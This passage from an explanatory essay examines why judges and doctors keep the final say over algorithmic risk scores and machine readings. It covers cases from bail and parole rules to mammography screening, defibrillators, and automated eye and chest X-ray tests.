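Judges' leniency toward young defendants is a large part of the explanation. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because young people seem less culpable. After Virginia introduced the scores, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, and young people's sentences would have become 53% longer relative to older people's. According to the 2024 study, full compliance would also have reduced incarceration overall.

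Two other findings complicate the case for letting the formula decide. Even under ideal conditions, scores of this kind explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. They could still sort people into higher and lower risk groups, but judges may already have known much of the information they provided. In studies such as the New York simulation, some of the judges' apparent prediction errors may be leniency toward young people, which judges would keep even if they knew the exact risk.

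### Loomis, racial bias and the California vote

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided how far a risk score may determine a sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges that followed a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept the formula secret, and the trial judge mentioned them when imposing six years in prison. Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, which includes the right to an individualized sentence based on accurate information.

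In *Loomis*, the court upheld the sentence but barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own, and reports must warn them about the tool's limits, such as its reliance on group data. Under this ruling, evidence that a tool is more accurate can't by itself replace the judge, because sentencing would still require an individualized decision. But the ruling controls the reasons judges give, and a judge who is swayed by a score can still list other reasons.

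In the same year, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in a Florida county. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. In this invented example, 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend in each group, as do 20% of those labelled low-risk.

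| Group of 100 | People who reoffend | High-risk labels | High-risk people who reoffend | Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 75 | 45 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| B | 30 | 25 | 15 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get it as a similar person in group B. As long as the recorded reoffending rates differ, no imperfect score can equalize both measures. Those rates may reflect heavier policing, since courts record arrests and convictions, not every crime. A human judge's predictions face the same conflict, but nobody publishes a judge's error rates by race.

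California nearly let court staff release people based on risk scores, without a judge's approval. A 2018 law would have abolished money bail and had court staff assess people after arrest. Staff would have released most people with low scores, while high-risk defendants would have waited in jail for a judge. Bail companies gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law. Some civil rights groups also opposed it because they distrusted the scores. Because a single vote decided the whole law, it is unclear how many people objected to the algorithm and how many wanted to keep money bail.

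### Where a score now decides

Kentucky had already done what California's voters rejected. Its Administrative Release program began in 2013 and released people who had low scores and were charged with certain minor, nonviolent offenses, on a promise to return to court. As of November 2015, individual judges could choose whether to use the program, but it became mandatory statewide in January 2017, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide*. It continues under another name. According to Darcy's *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (2026), staff must check whether each defendant qualifies, and they call a judge only for those who don't. The program now extends to people with moderate scores and those charged with some of the least serious felonies, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*.

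The rule narrows judges' discretion in only one direction. A defendant's score and charge can be enough for release without a judge, but only a judge can set conditions that might keep someone in jail. The courts said they wanted to speed up release and save resources for riskier defendants. They did not first show that the rule made better decisions than judges.

The later evidence is mostly favorable but shows a trade-off. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the program cut the time that eligible people spent in jail by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. For each additional missed appearance, defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail.

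Albright also separated the effect of dropping money bail from the effect of skipping the judge. Some defendants who were released automatically would otherwise have received unsecured bail, which requires no payment unless the person misbehaves. A judge would have let them out anyway, so requiring a judge's approval mainly kept them in jail longer. Releasing them automatically had almost no effect on their later behavior.

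Under a 2024 Louisiana law, prisoners with a moderate or high risk score on a tool called TIGER can't have a parole hearing. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had such scores, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told the news organization ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population. The parole board can no longer overrule a moderate or high score. It can still refuse parole to prisoners with low scores, and any release on parole now needs a unanimous vote.

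Nobody appears to have justified the law by showing that TIGER predicts better than the board. State corrections officials and university researchers built the tool to decide which prisoners needed counseling or training, and most of its inputs are facts about the past that a prisoner can't change. The bill's author argued that hopeless applications were crowding out deserving ones, but the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016.

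In 2021 the board unanimously paroled Alonzo Allen, who had a moderate score, after a prison warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction. Allen had kept to the terms of his parole for nearly four years when ProPublica reported the case. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old with the same score and a similar record, lost a scheduled hearing under the new law. The score leaves out information like the warden's account, though one success doesn't show that the board predicted well.

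The law was still in force in 2026, but many of the people it excludes will still leave prison through credits for good behavior. The Louisiana parole board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a new review of these prisoners, in which the board considers what supervision they need but can't change their eligibility for release. The reform's author defended it as efficient, but Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) report in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* that one research group expects the state's wider cuts to parole to double its prison population by 2034.

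The Dutch probation services have suspended a risk algorithm, but their officers still advise the courts. Officers wrote their advice using a structured questionnaire, then checked their judgment against the algorithm, called OxRec. A government inspectorate found that OxRec had swapped the formulas for people in and out of detention and used a wrong value for drug problems. These errors put about 21% of cases in the wrong category for general reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending. The probation services stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), and planned to resume once they had fixed the problems.

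Officers could carry on without the algorithm because they had always formed their own judgment first, and colleagues now check their work instead. But the software had been faulty since its introduction, and years of human review had not led the services to correct it. The ministry couldn't establish whether the errors had changed anyone's advice, because nobody can reconstruct how an officer weighed the score.

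### Why officials usually keep the decision

Judges sometimes pursue goals that a risk score leaves out, and Virginia's treatment of young defendants is good evidence of this. Such goals explain less about bail decisions, where the law often allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges did worse than the algorithm even at limiting that risk, and they still had the final say.

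Due process can explain why a judge must sign a prison sentence. It is less of an obstacle to automatic release, because a defendant who goes home has little reason to demand a hearing. It has not protected Louisiana's prisoners so far, although some legal scholars told ProPublica that the state's law may violate the constitutional ban on retroactively increasing punishment. A more accurate score would not answer that objection either.

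Distrust of the data contributed to California's vote and led to the Dutch pause. But distrust can lead people to drop a score, fix it or leave it as advice, and it doesn't explain why officials keep the final say over a score they consider sound. Concerns about racial bias also didn't stop Louisiana from giving its score more power than any other state has.

Fear of blame fits more of the history. A judge may end up in the news for releasing someone dangerous, but will probably never find out about jailing someone harmless. In interviews, Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that the first mistake has worse consequences for them. Members of the Dutch House of Representatives (2026) asked how many serious violent offenders had got out earlier because of OxRec's errors. Officials who fear this kind of question would probably find it easier to let a score keep people in prison, as Louisiana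 did, than to let it release them. If a score does release people, they would probably want it limited to minor charges and based on a rule that someone else made. Kentucky's program meets both conditions, since it excludes violent and sexual offenses and rests on an order of the state's Supreme Court.

The same motive can lead judges to accept less discretion, because under a binding rule they lose the blame as well as the power. A judge who dreads a bad release might be glad if release were automatic. That could explain why judges welcome a recommendation, but not why they override so many lenient ones, as Kentucky's judges did after 2011. Perhaps a recommendation offers too little protection when the judge still signs the order. Kentucky could have tested this between 2015 and 2017, when judges chose for themselves whether to use automatic release. Finding that elected judges in close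 races signed up more readily than those with safe seats would have been better evidence of blame avoidance than anything in the bail data so far.

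## Why do doctors still sign off on most machine readings?

Medicine should be a fairer test of machines than bail, because mistakes are discovered more often. A surgeon who operates can see whether the appendix was inflamed, and a breast cancer that screening missed usually shows up later. Hospitals can therefore compare doctors and machines on the same patients more easily than courts can compare judges and formulas, and they have had machines to compare for more than 50 years. Regulators now let a few devices act alone, but a doctor still has the final say over most of what medical machines produce.

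### The Leeds program for abdominal pain

In the early 1970s the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden, severe abdominal pain. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* lists it, under the name AAPhelp, among the earliest computer aids in clinical use. A doctor examined the patient and recorded the symptoms and signs. The program then applied Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, using the records of earlier patients. Suppose appendicitis and a harmless stomach ache are equally likely at first, and a symptom occurs in 70% of people with appendicitis and 35% of the others. A patient with the symptom is twice as likely to have appendicitis as not, so the probability of appendicitis is 67%. A second symptom with the same two-to-one ratio raises it to 80%.

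In de Dombal and colleagues' 1972 trial of 304 patients, the program's diagnosis was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. These were real emergency patients with known final diagnoses, so the trial demonstrated the program's superiority in Leeds. But the researchers offered it only as an aid, and surgeons continued to decide whether to operate.

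The program never matched its Leeds accuracy in other hospitals, which is probably the best reason for keeping the surgeon in charge. It depended on a doctor's judgment of signs such as tenderness, and doctors trained elsewhere may judge them differently. The program could still help, as in a 1986 study of 16,737 patients at eight British centers, where the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3% after doctors got it. That was a before-and-after comparison, and the doctors also got standard forms and feedback on their results, so the program may account for only part of the improvement.

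Doctors hadn't solved the problem by themselves in the meantime. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) followed 3,073 patients who came to a Swedish hospital with abdominal pain between 1997 and 2000. The first diagnosis was right in 54% of cases, even though doctors recorded their findings on a structured schedule. Most of these patients saw nonspecialists, so the figure isn't comparable with the senior doctors' in Leeds, but it suggests there was still plenty of room for a program to help.

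Payment is a poor explanation for what happened in Britain, where public hospital doctors earned salaries and would not have lost a fee for each diagnosis. Surgeons also had little need to defend their control of the work. The program couldn't examine patients, so a hospital that adopted it still needed a doctor at the bedside, who would already have an opinion. Ultrasound and CT scans later gave surgeons direct evidence that the program lacked, which made its advice less valuable.

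### Computer readings of the heart

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Computers have interpreted ECGs for decades, and the machine in a clinic typically prints a diagnosis beside the tracing. In 2007 the American Heart Association and two other cardiology bodies recommended that a physician review every computer report, and this remains normal practice.

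The computers make enough mistakes to justify some kind of check. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared automatic readings for 526 patients with a careful human analysis and found that about 39% were wrong. More than half of the faulty readings missed something, and more than half reported something that wasn't there, so some did both. People misread ECGs too. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* cites research that found major errors in up to 33% of interpretations. The two figures come from different tracings, and errors were probably counted differently, so they don't show whether the computer or the physician is more accurate.

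A Swedish study gives a better idea of what the physician adds. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, software diagnosed one of these two abnormal heart rhythms in 988 primary care patients and was wrong about 89 of them. The doctors left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they shouldn't have had. They therefore caught at most 53 errors, or about 60%. But the doctors would have made the diagnoses less accurate overall if they also rejected more than about 6% of the 899 correct ones.

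The computer can also make one kind of error much more often than another. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a test on 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached the hospital, half of them from patients with a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. The computer raised no false alarms among the 100 patients without this type of heart attack, but it missed 42 of the 100 who had it. If that result held up in a larger sample, a hospital could let the program call in the treatment team by itself and have a person read every tracing it classified as negative. That would support narrowing the sign-off requirement to negative results, but not removing it.

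Payment gives American physicians another reason to keep reading. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays one fee for recording an ECG and another for a physician's interpretation and written report. The second fee is small, but a physician can get through many tracings in one sitting, and a hospital that accepted the computer's reading couldn't claim that fee. Congress stopped Medicare from paying separately for many of these interpretations in 1992, then restored the fee from 1994. Comparing how often physicians wrote reports before, during and after those two years would be a good test of how much the fee matters. Payment can't be the whole explanation, because the Swedish doctors also read over the computer's diagnoses and had no Medicare fee to collect.

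### The sedation machine that failed

Sedasys, a machine from a Johnson & Johnson company, threatened a profession's income much more directly. It delivered the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or a similar examination of the upper digestive tract. A doctor-led team set the dose. The machine monitored the patient's breathing, oxygen and blood pressure, and checked alertness by prompting the patient to squeeze a handset. It could reduce or stop the drug without sign-off when breathing faltered, but only a clinician could raise the dose. The human check at stake was the presence of a specialist, because propofol's label reserved the drug for people trained in general anesthesia.

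The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its approval mainly on a trial of 1,000 patients. Half had Sedasys, and half had the usual alternative, in which a nurse gave older sedatives under the examining doctor's direction. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), 5% of colonoscopy patients on Sedasys had a significant drop in blood oxygen, compared with 15% of those in the other group. The colonoscopy patients on Sedasys also recovered from sedation in 2.7 minutes, compared with 6.3. But 12 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 in the other group. With only 17 such cases, that difference could be due to chance.

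The trial showed that Sedasys had advantages over a nurse using different drugs, but it did not compare the machine with an anesthesiologist, so it doesn't show that the machine could replace one. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had a financial interest in opposing Sedasys, and also a reasonable safety argument. According to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review, the society objected that there was too little safety data and that the machine couldn't prevent or manage a loss of consciousness.

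An advisory panel voted 8–2 for approval with conditions in 2009, but the FDA turned Sedasys down the following year. The agency approved the machine in May 2013, after the company added a training program and agreed that clinics would use it only on relatively healthy adults and only where an anesthesia provider was immediately available. The company also agreed to run two further studies, which might have let the FDA lift the provider requirement.

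Sales were poor, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, about 17 months after its launch. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reports that the machine could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200, and partly attributes its slow adoption to the anesthesiologists' campaign. *Case study*, from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, also mentions their opposition and the small number of routine procedures suited to the machine. Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* adds that the company was restructuring its whole medical device business at the time.

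The advertised saving was also less attractive than it looked. A clinic where nurses already gave the sedatives had no anesthesiologist's fee to save, so Sedasys was an extra expense. Elsewhere, anesthesiologists often billed insurers separately, so a clinic could pay for the machine while the insurer kept most of the saving. Having to keep an anesthesia provider nearby made saving money even harder. The anesthesiologists' campaign probably contributed to that restriction, but the cases of deep sedation also gave the FDA its own reason for it. Sedasys is therefore weak evidence that a profession can keep out a better machine, because nobody had shown that it was better than anesthesiologists.

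### How one radiologist replaced two

Breast screening offers the clearest example of AI reducing the amount of human review. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. From 2021 to 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that standard or to a process in which AI decided how many radiologists would read each examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

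1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 went to two, and the second could see what the first had decided.
3. The radiologists could see the score as they read the images. For scores of 8 to 10, they then looked again with the AI's marks on any suspicious areas.
4. They either cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The AI also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the alarm was obviously false.

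Among the first 80,000 or so women, 92% of examinations in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist. That group averaged 1.16 readings per examination, compared with 2.08 in the other group, which accounts for the 44% saving in work. The table shows what the radiologists found at each level of risk.

| AI risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
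|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with equally few false alarms. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI process was not substantially worse.

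ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, while 82 and 93 women, respectively, had interval cancers. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding 76 more cancers at screening, and there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the detection rate without helping anyone. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that women were worse off with one radiologist and AI than with two radiologists.

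### Is the AI better than a radiologist?

MASAI compared a radiologist and AI with two radiologists, so it didn't measure how well the AI would do alone. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, comes closer to measuring that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers there as two radiologists did, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%. This would make AI about as good as two radiologists at finding cancer, but not superior.

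In other comparisons, the result depends on the setting. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI ranked mammograms more accurately than radiologists did in reader studies, where radiologists read images selected for research. Compared with radiologists' past decisions in real screening programs, AI did about as well. Radiologists may perform differently in an experiment, where cancers are often more common and no patient is waiting for the result. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes a result more favorable to AI, from British screening records covering 115,973 scans. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader detected 7.54.

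The MASAI data suggest that radiologists are most useful for the examinations the AI rates as highest risk. The AI flagged 490 women's examinations as extremely high risk. Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have raised total recalls in the AI group by about a third, from 861 to 1,162. The radiologists may have missed some cancers among the other 301 women, but they spared many of them unnecessary tests.

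Radiologists found far fewer cancers for the time they spent on low-risk examinations. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours reading examinations with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer found, compared with about four hours for scores of 8 and 9.

### What screening programs decided

MASAI took place at one center, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Results elsewhere make it less likely that AI-supported reading will fail at new sites, as the Leeds program did. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false alarms fell and radiologists did 33.5% less reading. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither result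 comes from a randomized trial. Germany's program requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, so a screening program can improve detection with AI and still keep both radiologists.

Several Swedish and Danish programs have already adopted AI, mainly because they are short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Other countries have moved more slowly. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Ireland's health service was still "exploring" AI in October 2026 because of rising demand and its own staff shortage.

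Britain decided to run its own trial, EDITH, which had begun recruiting by late November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. Some women will have two human readers as usual. For others, AI will replace the second reader. In a third group, AI will sort examinations by risk, much as in MASAI, with one person reading the low-risk ones and two reading the high-risk ones. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), specifies that at least one person will read every image and that people will settle any disagreement about whether to recall someone.

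The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that tests have found the AI as accurate as a human expert at detecting cancer in a mammogram. If so, two AI systems might do as well as one AI and one person. EDITH's organizers have accepted that AI can replace one expert, but they won't test whether it can replace both, having ruled that out in advance.

### Who loses work when a reader goes

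Anesthesiologists campaigned against Sedasys, while radiologists helped design and run MASAI. The most likely reason is that Sedasys would have taken paid work from anesthesiologists, whereas the AI in Sweden took over readings that the country had too few radiologists to do. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH but warns that AI won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists. Radiologists who have more work than they can handle have little to fear from losing the second reading, though they might respond differently if AI threatened the first.

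Double reading also meant that European programs could drop one reader and still have a radiologist read every mammogram. Screening in South Korea normally uses one radiologist, so a program there can't drop a reader without leaving mammograms unread. The review of ten years of AI in mammography describes a Korean study in which AI support raised detection by 13.8%, but the AI supplemented the radiologist's work.

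Payment rules can reward the use of a machine while still protecting the doctor's role. In the early 2000s, Medicare began paying extra when a radiologist used an older kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2008 radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lång and colleagues note that the software increased false alarms and costs, and that its use in screening ultimately couldn't be justified. Medicare paid the extra fee on top of the radiologist's own, so nobody lost income when a clinic bought the software or had a financial reason to use it without a radiologist.

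### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, have tested the next step, in which AI labels low-risk examinations normal with no human reading and two radiologists read the rest with AI support (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). In their trial of 31,301 women, radiologists also gave the same examinations a standard double reading, so no one was cleared by the AI alone. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that about two-thirds of examinations needed no radiologist under the AI process. The process found about 15% more cancers than standard double reading but also recalled about 15% more women.

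By a rough estimate from the Swedish figures, screening would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers found in the AI group if nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7. The remaining 238 would still have exceeded the 203 that two radiologists found without AI in a group of almost the same size. Some of the six women may have reported a lump, which could have led to tests anyway. So a program could leave three-quarters of mammograms unread and probably find at least as many cancers as it did before AI.

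Lång and colleagues nevertheless defend keeping the radiologist's final decision, partly because it reduces false alarms and partly because it meets existing medical and legal requirements. The first reason applies to high-risk examinations, where the radiologists rejected most of the AI's strongest warnings. It is a weak reason for reading low-risk ones, since a woman whom the AI clears automatically can't get a false alarm from it. The remaining reasons to read those examinations are that a radiologist would catch a few cancers, and that it is unclear who would be responsible for missing them if nobody read the images.

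Fear of blame probably matters more in decisions about removing the last reader than the second. When one radiologist and an AI miss a cancer, a doctor has still looked at the image, but if a program leaves low-risk mammograms to AI alone, a woman with a missed cancer could find out that no doctor looked at hers. Most women who benefit from shorter waits or better detection will never know it. A screening program might therefore keep the last reader even if results would be better without one, although for now it can also cite the shortage of trials.

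EDITH can reduce that shortage while a person still reads every mammogram. Its single readers will examine a very large number of mammograms that the AI rates as low risk, and the researchers will follow the women for several years. Counting the cancers that only those readers caught would measure the value of the last human reading much more precisely than the six such cancers in MASAI.

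## Where has medicine let a machine act without a doctor?

Breast screening programs still have a radiologist look at every mammogram, but in some parts of medicine a machine can release a result or start treatment before any doctor is involved. Few of these machines had first outperformed a doctor in a fair comparison. Most were given work that no doctor was available to do, or routine cases in which a human check seldom changed anything.

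### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) treats cardiac arrest with an electric shock. A bystander sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the device analyzes the heart's rhythm. If it detects a rhythm that a shock might correct, it charges and prompts the bystander to press a button. The bystander can refuse, but can't make the device shock a rhythm it has classified as unsuitable. The button is there to give the bystander time to make sure nobody is touching the patient, not to have them review the diagnosis. Fully automatic models have no shock button.

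Doctors and ambulance crews used to read the heart rhythm themselves. In 1987, Cummins and colleagues compared this method with automated defibrillators among emergency technicians. The device recognized treatable rhythms about as well as the technicians did and gave the first shock roughly a minute sooner, but survival did not differ significantly. The trial showed that the device could match trained staff but did not establish that it was superior.

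Without an automated external defibrillator (AED), someone in cardiac arrest in a shopping center usually gets no shock until an ambulance arrives. Without CPR, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% with each minute of delay. The Public Access Defibrillation trial (2004) randomly assigned places such as shopping centers and apartment buildings to have volunteers trained in CPR alone or in both CPR and AED use. In places with AEDs, 30 of 128 people in cardiac arrest survived to leave the hospital, compared with 15 of 107 in places where volunteers were trained only in CPR. An AED would be worth having in such places even if it read heart rhythms somewhat less accurately than a cardiologist.

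The American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals for automated external defibrillators (AEDs) prioritize avoiding needless shocks. An AED should withhold the shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms, but it only has to detect more than 90% of cases of clear ventricular fibrillation, the main rhythm that needs a shock. In 2000 Congress protected people who use an AED in good faith from most lawsuits.

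### Cervical smears

A technician who screens a cervical smear searches tens of thousands of cells for a few abnormal ones. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed American laboratories where overworked staff were rushing through slides and missing cancers. Congress responded with a law that led to a limit of 100 slides a day for each technician and a requirement to recheck at least a tenth of the slides they had called normal. Regulators therefore knew that technicians made serious mistakes, and the daily limit made technicians' time scarcer.

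The FDA first approved a machine called AutoPap in 1995, to choose which Pap smear slides should be checked again after technicians had called them normal. In 1998 it let AutoPap examine slides before the technicians did. The machine scored every slide, and a laboratory could report the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, as normal without anyone looking at them. Technicians read the rest, and slides from women at high risk always went to a person. The 1998 approval rested on a trial that put about 25,000 slides through both the new process and ordinary practice, and the new process caught more abnormalities. The FDA therefore had evidence before it reduced the human check, although the trial tested technicians working with the machine, not the machine alone.

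The change didn't spread as far as it might have. A competing system, approved in 2003, picked out 22 areas of each slide for a technician to examine, so a person still looked at every slide. In a British trial published in 2011, machine-assisted reading detected 8% less serious precancer than manual reading, though the slides that the machine cleared by itself were rarely abnormal.

A different test later replaced most of the human reading of smears. Nearly all cervical cancer comes from human papillomavirus (HPV), and a laboratory analyzer can detect the virus's genetic material. In 2014 Ronco and colleagues pooled four European trials with about 176,000 women and found that HPV testing gave 60% to 70% more protection against invasive cancer than smears did. By 2019 England had fully switched to using the HPV test first, and technicians there now examine cells only from women who test positive.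 This is one of the clearest cases in medicine of human review being removed after a machine-read test proved superior. The change met little of the resistance that diagnostic software has faced, perhaps because people see it as a better test and not as a machine replacing someone's judgment.

### Routine laboratory results

Hospital laboratories release many blood results through autoverification. A computer checks each result against a list of rules, and a result that passes all of them goes straight into the patient's record. Suppose a patient's potassium is 4.2, in the normal range, and was 4.0 the day before. If the analyzer has passed its quality checks, the computer releases the result. It would hold a reading of 6.8 for a technologist, because that level can stop the heart and because damaged blood cells in the tube often cause a false high reading.

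Laboratories commonly let automated rules release 80% or more of their routine chemistry results without a technologist's review. A doctor still decides how to act on the results. Nobody had to prove that the rules were better than technologists at spotting errors. A person who looks through hundreds of normal results in a shift is unlikely to examine each one carefully, so the rules mostly replaced a review that was already cursory. The laboratory's director approves the rules and remains responsible for the results.

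### The eye test that needs no eye doctor

IDx-DR is a program that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorized it to give results in primary care clinics without a specialist reading the images. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the program recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result.

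Abràmoff and colleagues tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the pictures had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers took a second, more detailed set of images, which a specialist center in Wisconsin graded to establish who had retinopathy. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The program flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The paper reports 87.2% and 90.7% because it adjusts for the deliberate recruitment of some higher-risk patients. Both sets of figures exceed the targets set in advance, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

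No eye doctors examined the same patients for comparison, so the trial did not show that the program was better than they are. A small 2002 study by Lin and colleagues suggests it might be, since an ophthalmologist's examination detected only about a third of the cases that standard photographs revealed. But the program doesn't need to be better to be useful. If only half of the people with the disease see a specialist, and the specialist catches 95% of cases, about 48 in every 100 will get a diagnosis. A program that catches 87% and tests everyone at their usual clinic would find 87.

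The test has its own payment code, CPT 92229, which took effect in 2021 and covers automated analysis without a doctor's interpretation. Medicare first set a national rate for it in 2022, at about $45. Payment for electrocardiograms creates the opposite incentive, because a doctor must write a report to collect the interpretation fee. The test's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, also carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the program's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as directed. A family doctor who can't read retinal images could hardly check the result, and might refuse to use the program if they were liable for its errors.

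Even with all this in place, use grew slowly. In 2023 Wu and colleagues found about 15,000 claims under the code in a large database of US insurance claims, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. A clinic still has to buy a camera and find time for the test, and patients have to act on the result. In a 2024 trial with 164 young people, everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way completed an eye exam. However, only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result then saw a specialist.

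### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit got European certification for ChestLink, a program that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, using specialist chest radiologists to judge which X-rays were abnormal. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists who wrote the original reports had identified 72.3%. Some of that gap may be due to minor findings that those radiologists saw and chose not to mention.

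The program achieved this with a very cautious threshold, which cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. A radiologist would still have had to read more than 90% of all the images. A hospital could relax the threshold to save more work, but the program would then miss more disease.

Adoption has been limited. Through 2025, European hospitals mostly used chest X-ray AI to prioritize urgent cases or offer a second opinion, and the FDA had not authorized any product to report normal chest X-rays on its own. EU radiation rules make a practitioner responsible for evaluating the result of each exposure, so a hospital with certified software may still want a doctor to sign the report. There was good evidence that ChestLink misses less than radiologists do, but at its safest setting it gave hospitals little reason to reorganize their work.

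### Utah waives the rule first

A 2024 Utah law lets a state office temporarily waive regulations so that companies can test AI, and the office signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) introduced the program in January 2026 and described its AI as the first to legally prescribe routine refills.

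A patient confirms their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The program checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It refers doubtful cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

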